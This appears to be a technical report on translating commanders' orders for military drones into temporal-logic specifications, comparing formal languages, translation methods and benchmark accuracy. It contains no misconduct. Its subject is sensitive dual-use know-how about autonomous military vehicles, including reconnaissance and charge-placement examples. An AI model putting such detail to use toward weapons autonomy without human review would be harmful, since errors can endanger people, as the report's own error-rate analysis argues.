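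Model suppliers differ in how much of a schema they enforce. OpenAI's *structured outputs* documentation covers types, closed lists and numerical ranges, but excludes ranges for models fine-tuned by a customer. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation covers types and closed lists but not numerical ranges, which some of Anthropic's software helpers check after the model has answered. It also warns that the capitalization of a listed value may change, and that a refusal or a cut-off answer may not fit the schema. The vehicle's own software should therefore check every call, whichever model produced it.

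OpenAI also requires the model to return a value for every parameter. The commander gave no altitude, so the model would have to invent one. The usual remedy is to let the model return an empty value, which conventional software can replace with a default.

Calls that are valid individually can still form an invalid mission. Suppose the model issues three calls for the commander's order: search Area B for up to 900 seconds, inspect a truck for up to 240 seconds, and fly home within 180 seconds. Each call fits its schema, but together they allow 1,320 seconds, or 22 minutes. Similarly, two waypoints can both be outside the hospital zone while the straight line between them crosses it. Checking each call against its schema can't detect either mistake, because the rules apply to the whole sequence.

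Researchers working on software agents have faced the same problem. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system that records an agent's tool calls and checks whether the next one would break a rule, such as "confirm the customer's identity before opening an order". On customer-service tasks, it raised compliance from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5 and from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Sapien* (2026) allows a call only if the resulting sequence of calls could still be extended to one that the policy permits.

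Such a monitor can block a forbidden step, but it cannot make a vehicle return. If the vehicle is five minutes from the launch point after 19 minutes, it will return late whichever call comes next. Catching that mistake before launch requires checking the whole plan using realistic flight times.

### What the checks cost

The easiest useful check on a formula is to search for contradictions, which *Model checking* (2019) describes as a sanity check. The search is of limited use without facts from the map, because the software treats names as unrelated unless a formula relates them. For example, F area_B ∧ G ¬hospital (eventually reach Area B and never enter the hospital zone) passes the check on its own, but fails once G(area_B → hospital) is added, which states that the hospital zone covers all of Area B.

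For LTL, this check and model checking are both PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) found the same for LTLf in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) gives the running time of the early LTL algorithms as linear in the size of the model and exponential in the length of the formula. Orders are short, and the difficulty is usually the size of the model. The number of states doubles with every yes-or-no variable, so 30 variables give about a billion states. Later methods handle many states at once instead of listing them.

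Controller synthesis is harder because the software must find a strategy that works whatever the surroundings do. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) notes that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete for full LTL. In the worst case, the time grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula. That is 256 when n is 3 and about 18 billion billion when n is 6. Synthesis for LTLf has the same worst case, but its automata are much easier to build. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) reports that LTLf synthesis is now approaching the speed and scale of model checking, and shows how to apply the same techniques to problems in full LTL.

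GR(1) gives up some expressive power for faster synthesis. According to *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016), synthesis takes time proportional to nm|Σ|², where n and m are the numbers of recurring assumptions and goals, and |Σ| is the number of combinations of true and false predicates. With three assumptions, four goals and 10 predicates, synthesis takes about 13 million steps. With 20 predicates, it takes about a million times more, so GR(1) still requires a small set of predicates. Synthesis can be done before launch on a large computer. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) notes that the finished controller takes each step in constant time, though it may need a lot of memory.

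In general, less can be checked in STL. Tumova and colleagues describe verification and synthesis over continuous time as generally undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. Practical systems divide time into steps and turn the formula into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each "eventually" needs a yes-or-no variable for every step in its window, to mark when the requirement is met. The 20-minute return clause needs 1,201 of these variables at one step a second and 12,001 at ten. These problems are NP-hard, so no known method solves all of them quickly, but Tumova and colleagues report that good solvers find the best answer in reasonable time when the vehicle's motion and the predicates are linear or convex. The result covers only the chosen steps, so a vehicle flying at 15 metres a second could still clip a corner of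 the hospital zone between two of them.

Scoring one finished trajectory against an STL formula is far easier because it only requires computing minimums and maximums. Checking a tool call against its schema is easier still.

| Language | What it captures of the commander's order | What software can check before launch | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | Sequence and bans, but no times in seconds | Contradictions; every run of a model; whether a controller exists | PSPACE-complete for the first two; 2EXPTIME-complete for synthesis |
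| LTLf | As LTL, for a mission that ends | As LTL | As LTL, with simpler automata |
| GR(1) | Bans and repeated goals; one-off goals need memory predicates | Whether a controller exists | Polynomial in the number of states, exponential in the number of predicates |
| STL | All the clauses, with deadlines and margins | Whether a trajectory exists, at the chosen time steps | NP-hard in mixed-integer form; undecidable in general |
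| PDDL | Goals for each named object, and the effects of actions | Whether a plan exists | Exponential time when the plan must branch on what the vehicle observes |
| Behaviour tree | A procedure, with bans inside the actions | Structure; behaviour, after conversion to a model | Small for structure; as LTL for behaviour |
| Restricted tool calls | Separate actions with limits | Names, types and ranges | Small |

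The easiest forms to read tend to support the weakest checks. A commander could probably confirm a tool call to search Area B for trucks, and could follow a small behaviour tree as a drawing. A temporal formula is short but easy to get wrong, even for specialists. In their survey, Tumova and colleagues write the instruction to avoid an epoxy floor as ¬G epoxy, which requires only that the robot is off that floor at some moment. The correct formula is G ¬epoxy, which requires that the robot is never on it. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019) offers a partial remedy, a catalogue that matches common requirements to tested templates, so people can choose a named pattern instead of arranging the operators themselves.

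One system can use several of these languages. The model could fill in a tool call that the commander reads, and ordinary software could expand it into an STL formula using a fixed template. The commander would still depend on whoever wrote the template.

### What the languages express badly

Orders often contain terms that require judgement, such as "a suspicious truck" or "fly carefully". A formula can use "carefully" only after somebody has translated it into measurable limits, perhaps a speed below 5 metres a second and a distance of at least 50 metres from people. *Sapien* lets a policy include a condition in plain English, which a language model judges while the system runs. A vehicle that relied on such a condition would no longer have a translator-only design.

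Priorities are also difficult to express in STL. If the vehicle cannot both photograph the last truck and be back in 20 minutes, the formula is false whichever one it does. The score depends only on the worst margin, so it does not reflect which clause matters more to the commander. Ping and colleagues' system ranks safety rules above task goals, and weighted versions of STL attach a degree of importance to each clause. However, someone has to choose the weights, and few commanders would say how many seconds of delay one photograph is worth.

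All the languages in the table treat a predicate as true or false, or as a measurement that the system knows exactly. Probabilistic versions of temporal logic can require, for example, a 99 percent chance of staying outside the hospital zone. They depend on a model of the uncertainty in the wind, the position estimate and the detector, which an order does not provide. The order "photograph any trucks" also does not specify whether to photograph a shape that the detector rates as 60 percent likely to be a truck, though this choice affects how many pictures the vehicle takes and how long it stays out.

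## How does a language model turn an order into a specification?

Turning an order into a specification takes three steps: lifting, translation and grounding. A language model can do all of them in one go, but separating them makes it easier to find where a mistake arose.

### The example order, step by step

Lifting gives every word a number. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *GinSign*, define it as a labelling task: a word gets 0 if it belongs to no predicate, and n if it belongs to the nth. For the commander's order, one reasonable result is:

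| Words in the order | Placeholder | Predicate after grounding |
|---|---|---|
| "Search Area B" | prop_1 | searched(area_B) |
| "trucks", "any you find" | prop_2 | detected(truck) |
| "photograph" | prop_3 | photographed(truck) |
| "the hospital zone" | prop_4 | inside(hospital_zone) |
| "back" | prop_5 | at(launch_point) |

The other words get 0 and stay in place, which leaves "prop_1 for prop_2, prop_3 prop_2, stay out of prop_4, and be prop_5 within 20 minutes". The phrase "any you find" shares a placeholder with "trucks" because it refers to the same objects. "Stay out of" must stay outside the placeholders because it expresses the prohibition.

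The translation step turns the lifted sentence into a lifted formula:

F[0,1200](prop_1 ∧ prop_5) ∧ G ¬prop_4 ∧ G(prop_2 → F prop_3)

The formula has no deadline for the photographs because the order doesn't include one. This step doesn't depend on trucks or hospitals, so a model can learn it from examples about warehouses or traffic lights.

Grounding fills in the last column of the table. GinSign works from a "system signature", a list of the types, predicates and constants that the vehicle's software uses. For this drone, the types might be areas, places and object classes, and the constants would include area_B, launch_point and truck. A small language model chooses a predicate for each placeholder. Software then removes every constant of the wrong type for that predicate, and the model picks one of those left. The filter makes detected(area_B) impossible, but the model could still ground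 prop_4 as inside(area_B), which would ban the vehicle from the area it has to search.

Constants are the harder part, since people often use a different word from the one in the software. In three test domains, GinSign always chose the correct predicate from lists of four to seven. Each domain had between 44 and 175 constants, and GinSign scored 91 to 98 percent on these, using a measure that penalises both wrong and missing answers. GinSign does not handle time limits, so another component would have to convert "20 minutes" into 1,200 seconds.

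Quartey describes LIMP, a robot system that grounds free-form descriptions of places and objects instead of choosing from a closed list. The user can inspect a map showing what each phrase refers to. Free-form descriptions suit a robot in unfamiliar surroundings, but without a closed list the target classes are not fixed.

### Learning from examples, and correcting the result

The first translators built on language models were short of training data. In *NL2TL*, Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to help create 15,108 pairs of lifted sentences and STL formulas. When they asked GPT-3 for new pairs directly, the sentences all resembled the examples in the prompt. They then had a program generate random formulas and asked GPT-3 to describe each one in English. This produced more variety, but also absurd or tangled requirements. They filtered out many of these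 by having GPT-3 translate its own descriptions back into formulas. Human annotators spent about 150 hours correcting the pairs.

The researchers added another 13,000 pairs from older datasets and fine-tuned T5, a small language model, by training it further on this one task. It correctly translated 97.5 percent of the test sentences that GPT-3 had helped to write, but only 90.1 percent of instructions written by volunteers. The second figure better indicates how well it would translate a commander's orders, though both figures cover only lifted sentences. Accuracy also depended on the notation, at 97.5 percent when the formulas spelled out their operators as words in normal reading order and 73.1 percent when each operator came before the things it joined. GPT-4, which was released as the work was ending, scored 77.7 percent on 300 complete translations with a few examples in its prompt.

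*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) lets the user correct a translation piece by piece. Along with the formula, the model returns sub-translations, each pairing a phrase with its part of the formula, such as "stay out of the hospital zone" with G ¬hospital. The program queries the model several times and gives each sub-translation a confidence score based on how often it recurs. The user can edit, add or delete sub-translations, and the model translates again with the corrected ones in its prompt. This helps with sentences such as "a holds until b holds or always a holds", which a reader can group in two ways.

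Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected a neural translator to find difficult. Before any correction, nl2spec translated 44.4 percent correctly. Adding four of the sentences to the prompt as examples raised this to 58.3 percent, although those four still counted towards the score. In another test, a weaker model given sub-translations from a stronger one correctly translated four of 11 sentences that it had previously got wrong. Correct sub-translations therefore help, but a commander could supply them only by recognising that G ¬hospital is right and F ¬hospital is wrong.

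Both approaches have successors. *ReasonSTL* (2026) trains an STL translator with access to tools and with rewards for its intermediate steps. *ClarifySTL* (2026) uses an interactive agent that clarifies the requirements with the user. *T3 Planner* (2025) prompts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without specially training it. However, it relies on annotators who know formal methods to check the grammar and meaning of its formulas, and few field units would have such people.

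### Restricting what the model can write

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Before the model chooses a token, constrained decoding removes those that would break a rule.

English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, apply this to temporal logic in a system called GraFT. If z(v) is the score of token v, and V is the set of tokens that the grammar allows next, the probabilities become:

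```
p(v) = exp(z(v)) / (sum of exp(z(u)) over all u in V),   if v is in V
p(v) = 0,                                                otherwise
```

Suppose the model has written "G ¬". The grammar allows an opening bracket, another operator such as F, or a placeholder, but not ∧ or a closing bracket. At each step, GraFT restricts the model to between one and 20 of the roughly 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. It applies the same restriction during training, so the model doesn't have to learn to avoid tokens that it can never write.

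GraFT also restricts lifting, the step that replaces phrases in the order with placeholders. It uses a separate model that can only label the words, not rewrite them. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to do this step, it reworded the sentence to read more smoothly and dropped the word "eventually", which the translation step needed.

English and colleagues report that GraFT improved on earlier methods by an average of 5.49 percentage points end to end and 14.06 points out of domain. With 2,000 training examples, it scored above 99 percent on each of three datasets, but these contain only 39, 142 and 188 distinct formulas. The out-of-domain figure averages nine scores, six of which come from datasets used in training. When each dataset was left out of training in turn, the average gain on the omitted dataset was 9.2 points, and GraFT's accuracy was 63.2, 41.1 and 21.2 percent.

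All of those formulas were grammatical, yet in the worst case nearly four out of five were wrong. Constrained decoding guarantees a well-formed specification, and with a list of permitted names it can also guarantee that every name exists. The specification may still not match the order. For example, F hospital, which sends the vehicle into the hospital zone, is as well formed as G ¬hospital, which keeps it out.

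*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) replaces free text generation with a fixed set of questions about the order, such as whether it names a place to avoid and which place that is. A network with 421 million parameters, small by current standards, answers all the questions in a single pass, and ordinary code assembles the answers into a formula. For orders with nested conditions, a second version builds the formula from the top down, choosing a symbol for each open position until none remains.

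They tested the first version on commands for an uncrewed mine rover, with 36 predicates and 11 families of command. One family covers placing an explosive charge and leaving the blast zone in time. LTL can't express a time limit in seconds, so each permitted deadline (30, 60 or 120 seconds) has its own predicate, and somebody would have to add another for the commander's 20-minute deadline.

| Translator | Mine rover commands | Formula structures absent from training |
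|---|---|---|
| Schön and colleagues' translators | 95.4% | 66.3% |
| Best fine-tuned local language model | 83.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, in the cloud | 97.2% | 74.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, in the cloud | 96.2% | 73.3% |

The rover translator took 1.3 seconds per command on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, so a vehicle could run it on board when jamming blocks access to the cloud. Its high score comes from a favourable test, in which every command belonged to one of the 11 families. The last column, which tests models on deeply nested sentences about colours, shows that even leading models get about a quarter of difficult formulas wrong.

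Schön and colleagues split accuracy into the probability that the translator can produce the right formula and the probability that it then chooses that formula. On a set of 678 orders for a delivery robot, the translator could produce 99.4 percent of the intended formulas but got only 80 percent right. Almost all the errors therefore occurred when the right formula was available but the translator chose another.

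If this translator recognises nothing in an order, it returns the formula "true", which every mission satisfies. The researchers chose this only to keep the output well formed. A vehicle given "true" in place of the commander's order could cross the hospital zone without violating its specification, so an operational system should reject the order instead of returning "true".

### Tool calls and behaviour trees

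The same kind of decoding can restrict tool calls. When the model fills in a call to search an area, the decoder allows only the listed areas in one field and only the listed target classes in another. In Uysal and colleagues' drone software, the model returns a list of typed calls. For the commander's order, the list would be roughly "take off", "search Area B for trucks with photography turned on" and "fly home". Restricted decoding constrains each call but not the list as a whole.

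According to *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), most work on constrained decoding addresses syntax or rules about text alone. The paper's system also removes any action whose preconditions do not hold in the current state. For example, it would block a call to photograph a truck before the uncrewed vehicle had reached it. However, its language model chooses the actions rather than only translating the order.

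A behaviour tree needs a grammar that tracks nesting. Each sequence or fallback node opens positions for its children, and every branch must end in a listed condition or action. A decoder can enforce these rules much as it enforces a formula's grammar, but the rules don't determine the order of the branches, so a model that writes the whole tree also sets the mission's priorities. A template with the branches already in place would leave the model only the areas, classes and times to fill in. Zuzuárregui and Carpin's farm planner instead lets a model write the plan and checks it against a separate formula.

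A closed list of target classes can lead the model to choose the wrong target. Suppose the commander wants the vehicle to look for ambulances, but the schema allows only trucks, cars and boats. A model that can write freely may put "ambulance", which the checker will reject. If the decoder blocks that word, the model may put "truck" instead, which passes the check and sends the vehicle looking for the wrong class. The list therefore needs a "none of these" entry that stops the translation.

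### Voting among equivalent formulas

Sampling the model repeatedly gives some evidence about meaning that a grammar cannot provide. Two formulas can look different and mean the same thing, as G ¬hospital and ¬F hospital do, so a useful vote among the samples has to count equivalent formulas together.

In *SELP*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues have a language model explain and paraphrase an order 20 times, and a fine-tuned model writes 10 formulas for each version. A program tests which of the 200 formulas are logically equivalent, and a formula from the largest equivalent group becomes the specification. This voting raised accuracy from 88.4 to 98.0 percent on drone navigation orders and from 87.4 to 95.2 percent on orders for a robot arm.

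Wu and colleagues reason that taking a majority vote over repeated attempts makes a model highly reliable if it is right more than half the time, but this condition must hold for each order separately. If the model gets a particular order right in six attempts out of ten, a vote over 200 attempts will almost always select the right answer. If it misreads a phrase in the same way most of the time, the vote will select the misreading. A model with an average accuracy of 88 percent can still misread some orders most of the time.

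SELP also uses a language model to write the plan. An automaton built from the winning formula blocks any step that would make the formula impossible to satisfy. With this blocking, 95.2 percent of the drone plans satisfied the task, compared with 80.8 percent without it. A conventional program that searched for plans by brute force from the formulas reached 84.6 percent because it often ran out of its 300 seconds. Brute force is a weak substitute for a modern planner, but the result shows that removing the language model from planning can lower the success rate if the conventional planner is too slow.

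### Asking for help when the model is unsure

A vote always produces a winner, however narrow the margin. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, use disagreement between repeated answers to decide when to ask for help. The user sets a target success rate, written 1 − α, and the method aims to produce a formula equivalent to the order with at least that probability. It builds the formula through a series of questions:

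1. The prompt gives GPT-4o the order, the robot's skills and the formula so far, and asks for the next operator or predicate. After "G ¬", the right answer for the commander's order is "hospital".
2. The program asks the same question 10 times. It discards answers that break the rules and merges near-synonyms such as "car" and "vehicle". Each answer's share of the valid responses is its confidence score.
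3. Every answer that scores at or above a threshold becomes a candidate. If there is only one, the program adds it to the formula.
4. If there are several, the program puts the question to a second model, DeepSeek v3, and keeps the candidates that both models support.
5. If more than one candidate remains, the user picks. If none is right, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

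The program repeats these steps until the model returns an end mark.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how large a set of candidates must be. The researchers took 200 orders with known formulas. For each order, they found the lowest confidence score that either model gave to a right answer at any step, and subtracted it from 1. A high result means that at least one model came close to missing a right answer. They then ranked the 200 results from smallest to largest and took the one at position

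k = (200 + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

For a 95 percent target, k is 191, and for 99 percent it is 199. The threshold is 1 − q, where q is the result at position k.

Suppose q is 0.6, so the threshold is 0.4. If seven of GPT-4o's ten answers after "G ¬" are "hospital" and the other three are "area_B", only "hospital" qualifies. A stricter target might lower the threshold to 0.2, in which case both answers would qualify and the program would consult the second model.

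The guarantee follows from the ranking. If a new order comes from the same source as the 200, its result is equally likely to land in any of the 201 positions. It falls within the first 191 with probability at least 191/201, or just over 95 percent. When it does, the right answer is among the candidates at every step. The method counts a whole order as one case because each question depends on the previous answers.

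| Target | Second model? | Success rate | Questions that went to the user | Formulas that needed the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Yes | 94.44% | 0% | 0% |
| 97% | Yes | 96.77% | 0.279% | 2.5% |
| 99% | Yes | 99.24% | 0.378% | 4% |
| 95% | No | 95.33% | 3.41% | 30% |
| 97% | No | 97% | 4.03% | 36% |
| 99% | No | 98.2% | 7.43% | 36.5% |

Each success rate is an average over 10 runs of 20 test orders, so small shortfalls against the target may be due to chance. The second model makes little difference to accuracy but reduces the user's work. At the 99 percent target, it cut the share of formulas that needed help from 36.5 to 4 percent.

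Most of the remaining errors were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote a formula that required the robot to be at the monument from the first step. A check for contradictions would catch this mistake if it included the robot's starting position.

Sundarsingh and colleagues also compared translation with direct planning. On 182 orders, their translator scored 87.4 percent when it took GPT-4o's most frequent answer at each step without asking for help. CMAS, a planner in which a language model turns the order straight into actions, scored 88 percent. The comparison assumes that a conventional planner would find a correct plan for every correct formula. Even on that assumption, writing a formula did not make the result more accurate. The translator's improvement came from calibration, the second model and the user. Other researchers have also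 added conformal prediction to language-model planners. The formula itself is useful because software can check a plan against it.

The guarantee depends on new orders resembling the calibration orders. The researchers calibrated the system on delivery tasks and then tested it on orders about communications, exploration and conversation with people. At the 99 percent target, success fell to 84.5 percent, but the share of formulas that needed the user's help rose only from 4 to 6 percent, so an operator would have had little warning that the guarantee no longer applied. Even when it does apply, the guarantee is an average over all orders. With a 99 percent success rate, most of the failures could still be on one rare kind of order, such as those with several prohibitions.

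It also depends on the user picking the right candidate whenever it is offered. The candidates are operators and predicates, so a commander might have to choose between ∧ and U. The commander would need training or a display that explains each option in plain English.

Calibration also builds in one person's reading of ambiguous orders. One test order was to avoid a region until reaching a certain street "while" delivering a pass. This can reasonably be translated into two formulas that are not equivalent, and the researchers counted one as wrong. They warn that performance may suffer if the person who labels the calibration orders reads orders differently from the person who later gives them. So the labels for a military system would have to come from people who read orders as its commanders do.

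ConformalNL2LTL also takes object names from the order rather than from a predefined list. An order to find ambulances would produce a valid predicate about ambulances, even if nobody had approved that class. Developers could prevent this by discarding names that are not on an approved list in the second step, but they would then have to recalibrate the system.

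## How accurate are the translations when the whole task is scored?

In the most detailed public test of these translators, one system got every formula right when the sentences were already lifted, meaning that placeholders had replaced the names of places and objects. It got only about half right when it had to start from plain English and name the actual places and objects. Newer systems do much better, but scores still depend heavily on the test's contents and scoring method.

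### Three ways to mark a translation

Exact match compares the translator's formula with a reference formula, symbol by symbol. It would mark ¬F hospital as wrong if the reference were the equivalent G ¬hospital. *ReasonSTL* uses a looser version that ignores the order of clauses joined by "and" and allows small numerical differences. Even so, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26 percent by matching on the paper's English test, and 53 percent when people judged the meaning of a sample of 100 answers. The paper's own small model, trained on the reference notation, scored 51 percent by matching, about twice Claude's score, but the same 53 percent when people judged the meaning.

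A program can determine whether two formulas are logically equivalent, meaning that they accept exactly the same traces. The lifted version of this test compares placeholders only, so it accepts F prop_1 even if a later step links prop_1 to Area D instead of Area B. The grounded version also requires the right names, so it can reject a good translation that uses another name for the same thing. For this reason, *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) relies on language models as judges, after comparing them with human experts.

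Equivalence scores also depend on the reference formulas being right. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) audited four test sets and removed 5.7 percent of the pairs because the formula was wrong, was trivially true or false, or changed its meaning on finite traces. In one set, 76 percent of the test pairs also appeared in the training data. In two others, 31 percent of the pairs had more than one defensible reading. For example, "First search Area B, then go to the launch point" may or may not forbid the vehicle from being at the launch point before the search. A vehicle that starts there cannot satisfy the strict reading, but a test with a single reference formula could still accept only that reading.

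A third method checks the formula against sample traces, with at least one that it should accept and one that it should reject. This can miss errors that the samples don't exercise. Suppose the vehicle completes the commander's order in the good trace, and does the same in the bad trace but crosses the hospital zone. The formula G ¬hospital correctly accepts the first and rejects the second, although it doesn't require the vehicle to search anything or come home.

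### VLTL-Bench

English and colleagues built VLTL-Bench (Verifiable Linear Temporal Logic Benchmark) to score each step of the conversion separately. It has three settings: a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission, and a city where the system changes traffic lights and photographs vehicles. Each setting has more than 7,300 sentences, all generated from the same 43 templates. The researchers took 36 templates from the expert-written sentences used to test nl2spec and wrote the other seven themselves. To generate each sentence, a program fills a template with random actions and objects. It also writes the matching formula, one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. GPT-4o then filtered out sentences that it classified as nonsensical or incorrect.

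The table gives the best score for each step.

| Step | Best system | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting: overlap with the right words | GPT-4.1-mini | 94.4% | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| Translation of lifted sentences | NL2TL, using T5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding: single predicates | Best GPT model for each setting | 82.3% | 69.5% | 34.4% |
| Grounding: every predicate in a sentence | Best GPT model for each setting | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
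| Whole task | NL2TL with the best other parts | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |
| Verification: right verdict on both traces | NL2TL with the best other parts | 54.4% | 60.8% | 46.2% |

Grounding was the weak step, especially in the warehouse, where a sentence might call a bench a "long chair". Adding the setting's full list of names to the prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's warehouse score from 23.8 to 34.4 percent of predicates, but cut its traffic score from 67.4 to 27.9 percent. The other two frameworks, nl2spec and NL2LTL, scored between 26 and 38 percent on the whole task.

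The whole-task scores are best treated as approximate. In two of the three settings they are higher than the share of sentences with every predicate right, so the two scores can't be based on the same standard. The perfect translation score is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the training and test sentences use the same 43 templates.

The verification scores almost match the whole-task scores, so two traces were enough to expose nearly all the wrong formulas. This is probably because most of the errors were wrong names, which make a formula reject a trace it should accept. Traces may be less effective at catching errors when a translator gets the names right but omits a clause.

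### Results with newer systems

The GPT models in that study were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, all long superseded. English and colleagues later developed GinSign, a grounding system that uses small models trained for the task. On the same benchmark, it scored 93.4 percent on the whole task in search and rescue, 98.3 percent with traffic lights and 95.0 percent in the warehouse, so much of the earlier failure was due to the grounding method rather than an inherent limit.

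However, GinSign's training data included the benchmark's names. Its grounding score fell from 94.2 to 66.7 percent on warehouse names held out of training. An armed force that adds a new place or target class would therefore have to retest the translator, and perhaps retrain it.

Two 2026 studies tested leading general-purpose models on comparable tasks and scored the translations by logical equivalence. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested models on VLTL-Bench's lifted templates and on 5,900 new sentences built from randomly generated formulas. They also tested one model on orders for a robot moving between coloured regions. Schön and colleagues tested newer models, but not on VLTL-Bench.

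| Test | Claude model | GPT model |
|---|---|---|
| VLTL-Bench templates, lifted | Opus 4.7: 76.2% | GPT-5.5: 73.8% |
| Randomly generated formulas, lifted | Opus 4.7: 69.0% | GPT-5.5: 66.8% |
| Robot in coloured regions, grounded | Opus 4.7: 48.4% | Not tested |
| Delivery-robot orders | Opus 5.5: 91.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 88.5% |

The scores on VLTL-Bench's templates are surprisingly low, given that GPT-4.1-mini, a much weaker model, scored 88 to 92 percent on sentences from the same templates when prompted through nl2spec. The prompts and the mix of sentences differed, so part of the score probably reflects whether the model has seen what phrases such as "holds next" mean in the test. A military user could likewise improve a translator by giving it examples of how the user's own commanders phrase orders.

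Some of the apparent errors are faults in the tests. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that every model had failed on and rewrote 29.3 percent of the full set, which raised the average score by about 10 percentage points. Many of their formulas are also far more complex than a typical order.

The mine rover results are still the most relevant to a drone, because the models had to choose from a fixed list of predicates. Both of the newer models scored above 96 percent on that test. In the delivery test, a simple rule had already extracted the candidate predicates from each order, which made grounding easier. Schön and colleagues ran each cloud model only once and set GPT-6 Astra to low reasoning effort, so it might do better with more.

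Timed orders appear to be harder to translate. *ReasonSTL* includes about 200 hand-written requirements in English and Chinese, many of which involve units or time limits. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the reference on 53 percent of them, and the paper's own model did so on 54 percent. Strict matching probably understates both scores. The requirements concern engineering signals such as speed and voltage, but the commander's 20-minute limit needs the same kind of conversion.

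### What the tests leave out

Most sentences in these tests come from templates or from language models that paraphrase formulas. A typical VLTL-Bench sentence begins "If deliver aid to the safe rescuer holds and request assistance holds next", which is not how a commander would phrase an order. Schön and colleagues describe human-written instructions as scarce and limited to specific systems.

The tests also contain few long orders. Saha and colleagues compared short commands, averaging nine words, with sections of Virginia's driving law, averaging 273. Four translators produced equivalent formulas for 86.7 percent of the short commands but only 25.0 percent of the legal sections. The commander's order has 21 words and five predicates, while no VLTL-Bench template has more than three predicates. A translator that grounds each predicate correctly 82.3 percent of the time, the best score in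 search and rescue, would get all five right only about 38 percent of the time.

Long orders also allow more readings. The commander's "within 20 minutes" clearly applies to coming back, but it could also set how long the hospital zone is off limits. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) asked ChatGPT to list every valid reading of five ambiguous sentences. ChatGPT returned 14 formulas, 11 of which matched a valid reading. The main fault in the other three was a restriction attached to the wrong time.

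There seems to be no public test set of real military orders. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2022) collected perhaps the nearest substitute, more than 1,000 examples of strategies that people described for the board game Risk. Real orders would also contain call signs, abbreviations and references to earlier orders.

All the scores above start from written text, so they don't measure how radio noise or speech recognition errors affect the final specification. *VoicePilot* (2024), a study of people giving spoken commands to a feeding robot, lists transcription errors among the problems. Some participants also spoke before the beep, which cut off their first words. If a radio clipped the start of "Stay out of the hospital zone", the translator might receive only "the hospital zone" and treat it as a destination. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal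 Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) calls noise and signal distortion significant challenges for controlling drones by voice. It adds that most tests of systems combining speech recognition with language models have taken place in controlled or simulated conditions.

If a speech recogniser gets each word right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will transcribe all 21 words of the commander's order correctly 81 percent of the time (0.99²¹). Many mistakes, such as a missing "the", would be harmless, but a wrong letter for the search area would not be.

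### What an error rate means in use

A translator that got 99 percent of orders right would be more accurate than any general-purpose model in the 2026 tests, but it would still produce an average of two wrong specifications for every 200 orders. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 specifications are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent.

| Accuracy per order | Wrong specifications in 200 orders, on average | Chance of none |
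|---|---|---|
| 91.0% (Claude Opus 5.5, delivery orders) | 18 | Practically zero |
| 97.2% (Claude Opus 5.5, mine rover) | 5.6 | 0.3% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

To have a 95 percent chance of translating 200 orders without an error, the translator could get only about one order in 3,900 wrong. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers would need it to translate about 11,700 representative orders in a row without a mistake. The mine rover test had 599 commands. These figures cover wrong specifications before anyone reviews them, so the number that reach a vehicle also depends on how many the operator catches.

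Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic because similar orders tend to fail together. Bayat and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, and they grouped different wordings of the same formula in their statistics because the results were correlated. If a translator that averages 99 percent accuracy across all users always mistranslates one phrase, a unit that uses the phrase in one of every 20 orders will get 10 wrong specifications in 200 orders. If errors were independent, the chance of 10 or more would be about 1 in 25,000.

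## What existing autonomy software and standards would the specification drive?

Most uncrewed vehicles already have software that would carry out a mission specification, but it usually accepts routes, task lists or single commands rather than temporal-logic formulas. A second translation must therefore convert the specification into one of these formats, and it can lose parts of an order that the language model translated correctly.

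### The layers of an autonomy stack

An autonomy stack is the conventional software that perceives, plans, navigates and steers. Designs vary, but most have these layers:

- The mission planner decides which tasks to do, in what order and with which vehicle. It often runs at a ground station before launch.
- The executive keeps track of the current task, starts the next one and responds to failures. A behaviour tree can do this job.
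- The motion planner finds a path around obstacles to the next point.
- The autopilot follows that path by adjusting the motors or control surfaces many times a second.

Perception software runs alongside these layers and supplies the vehicle's position and any detections.

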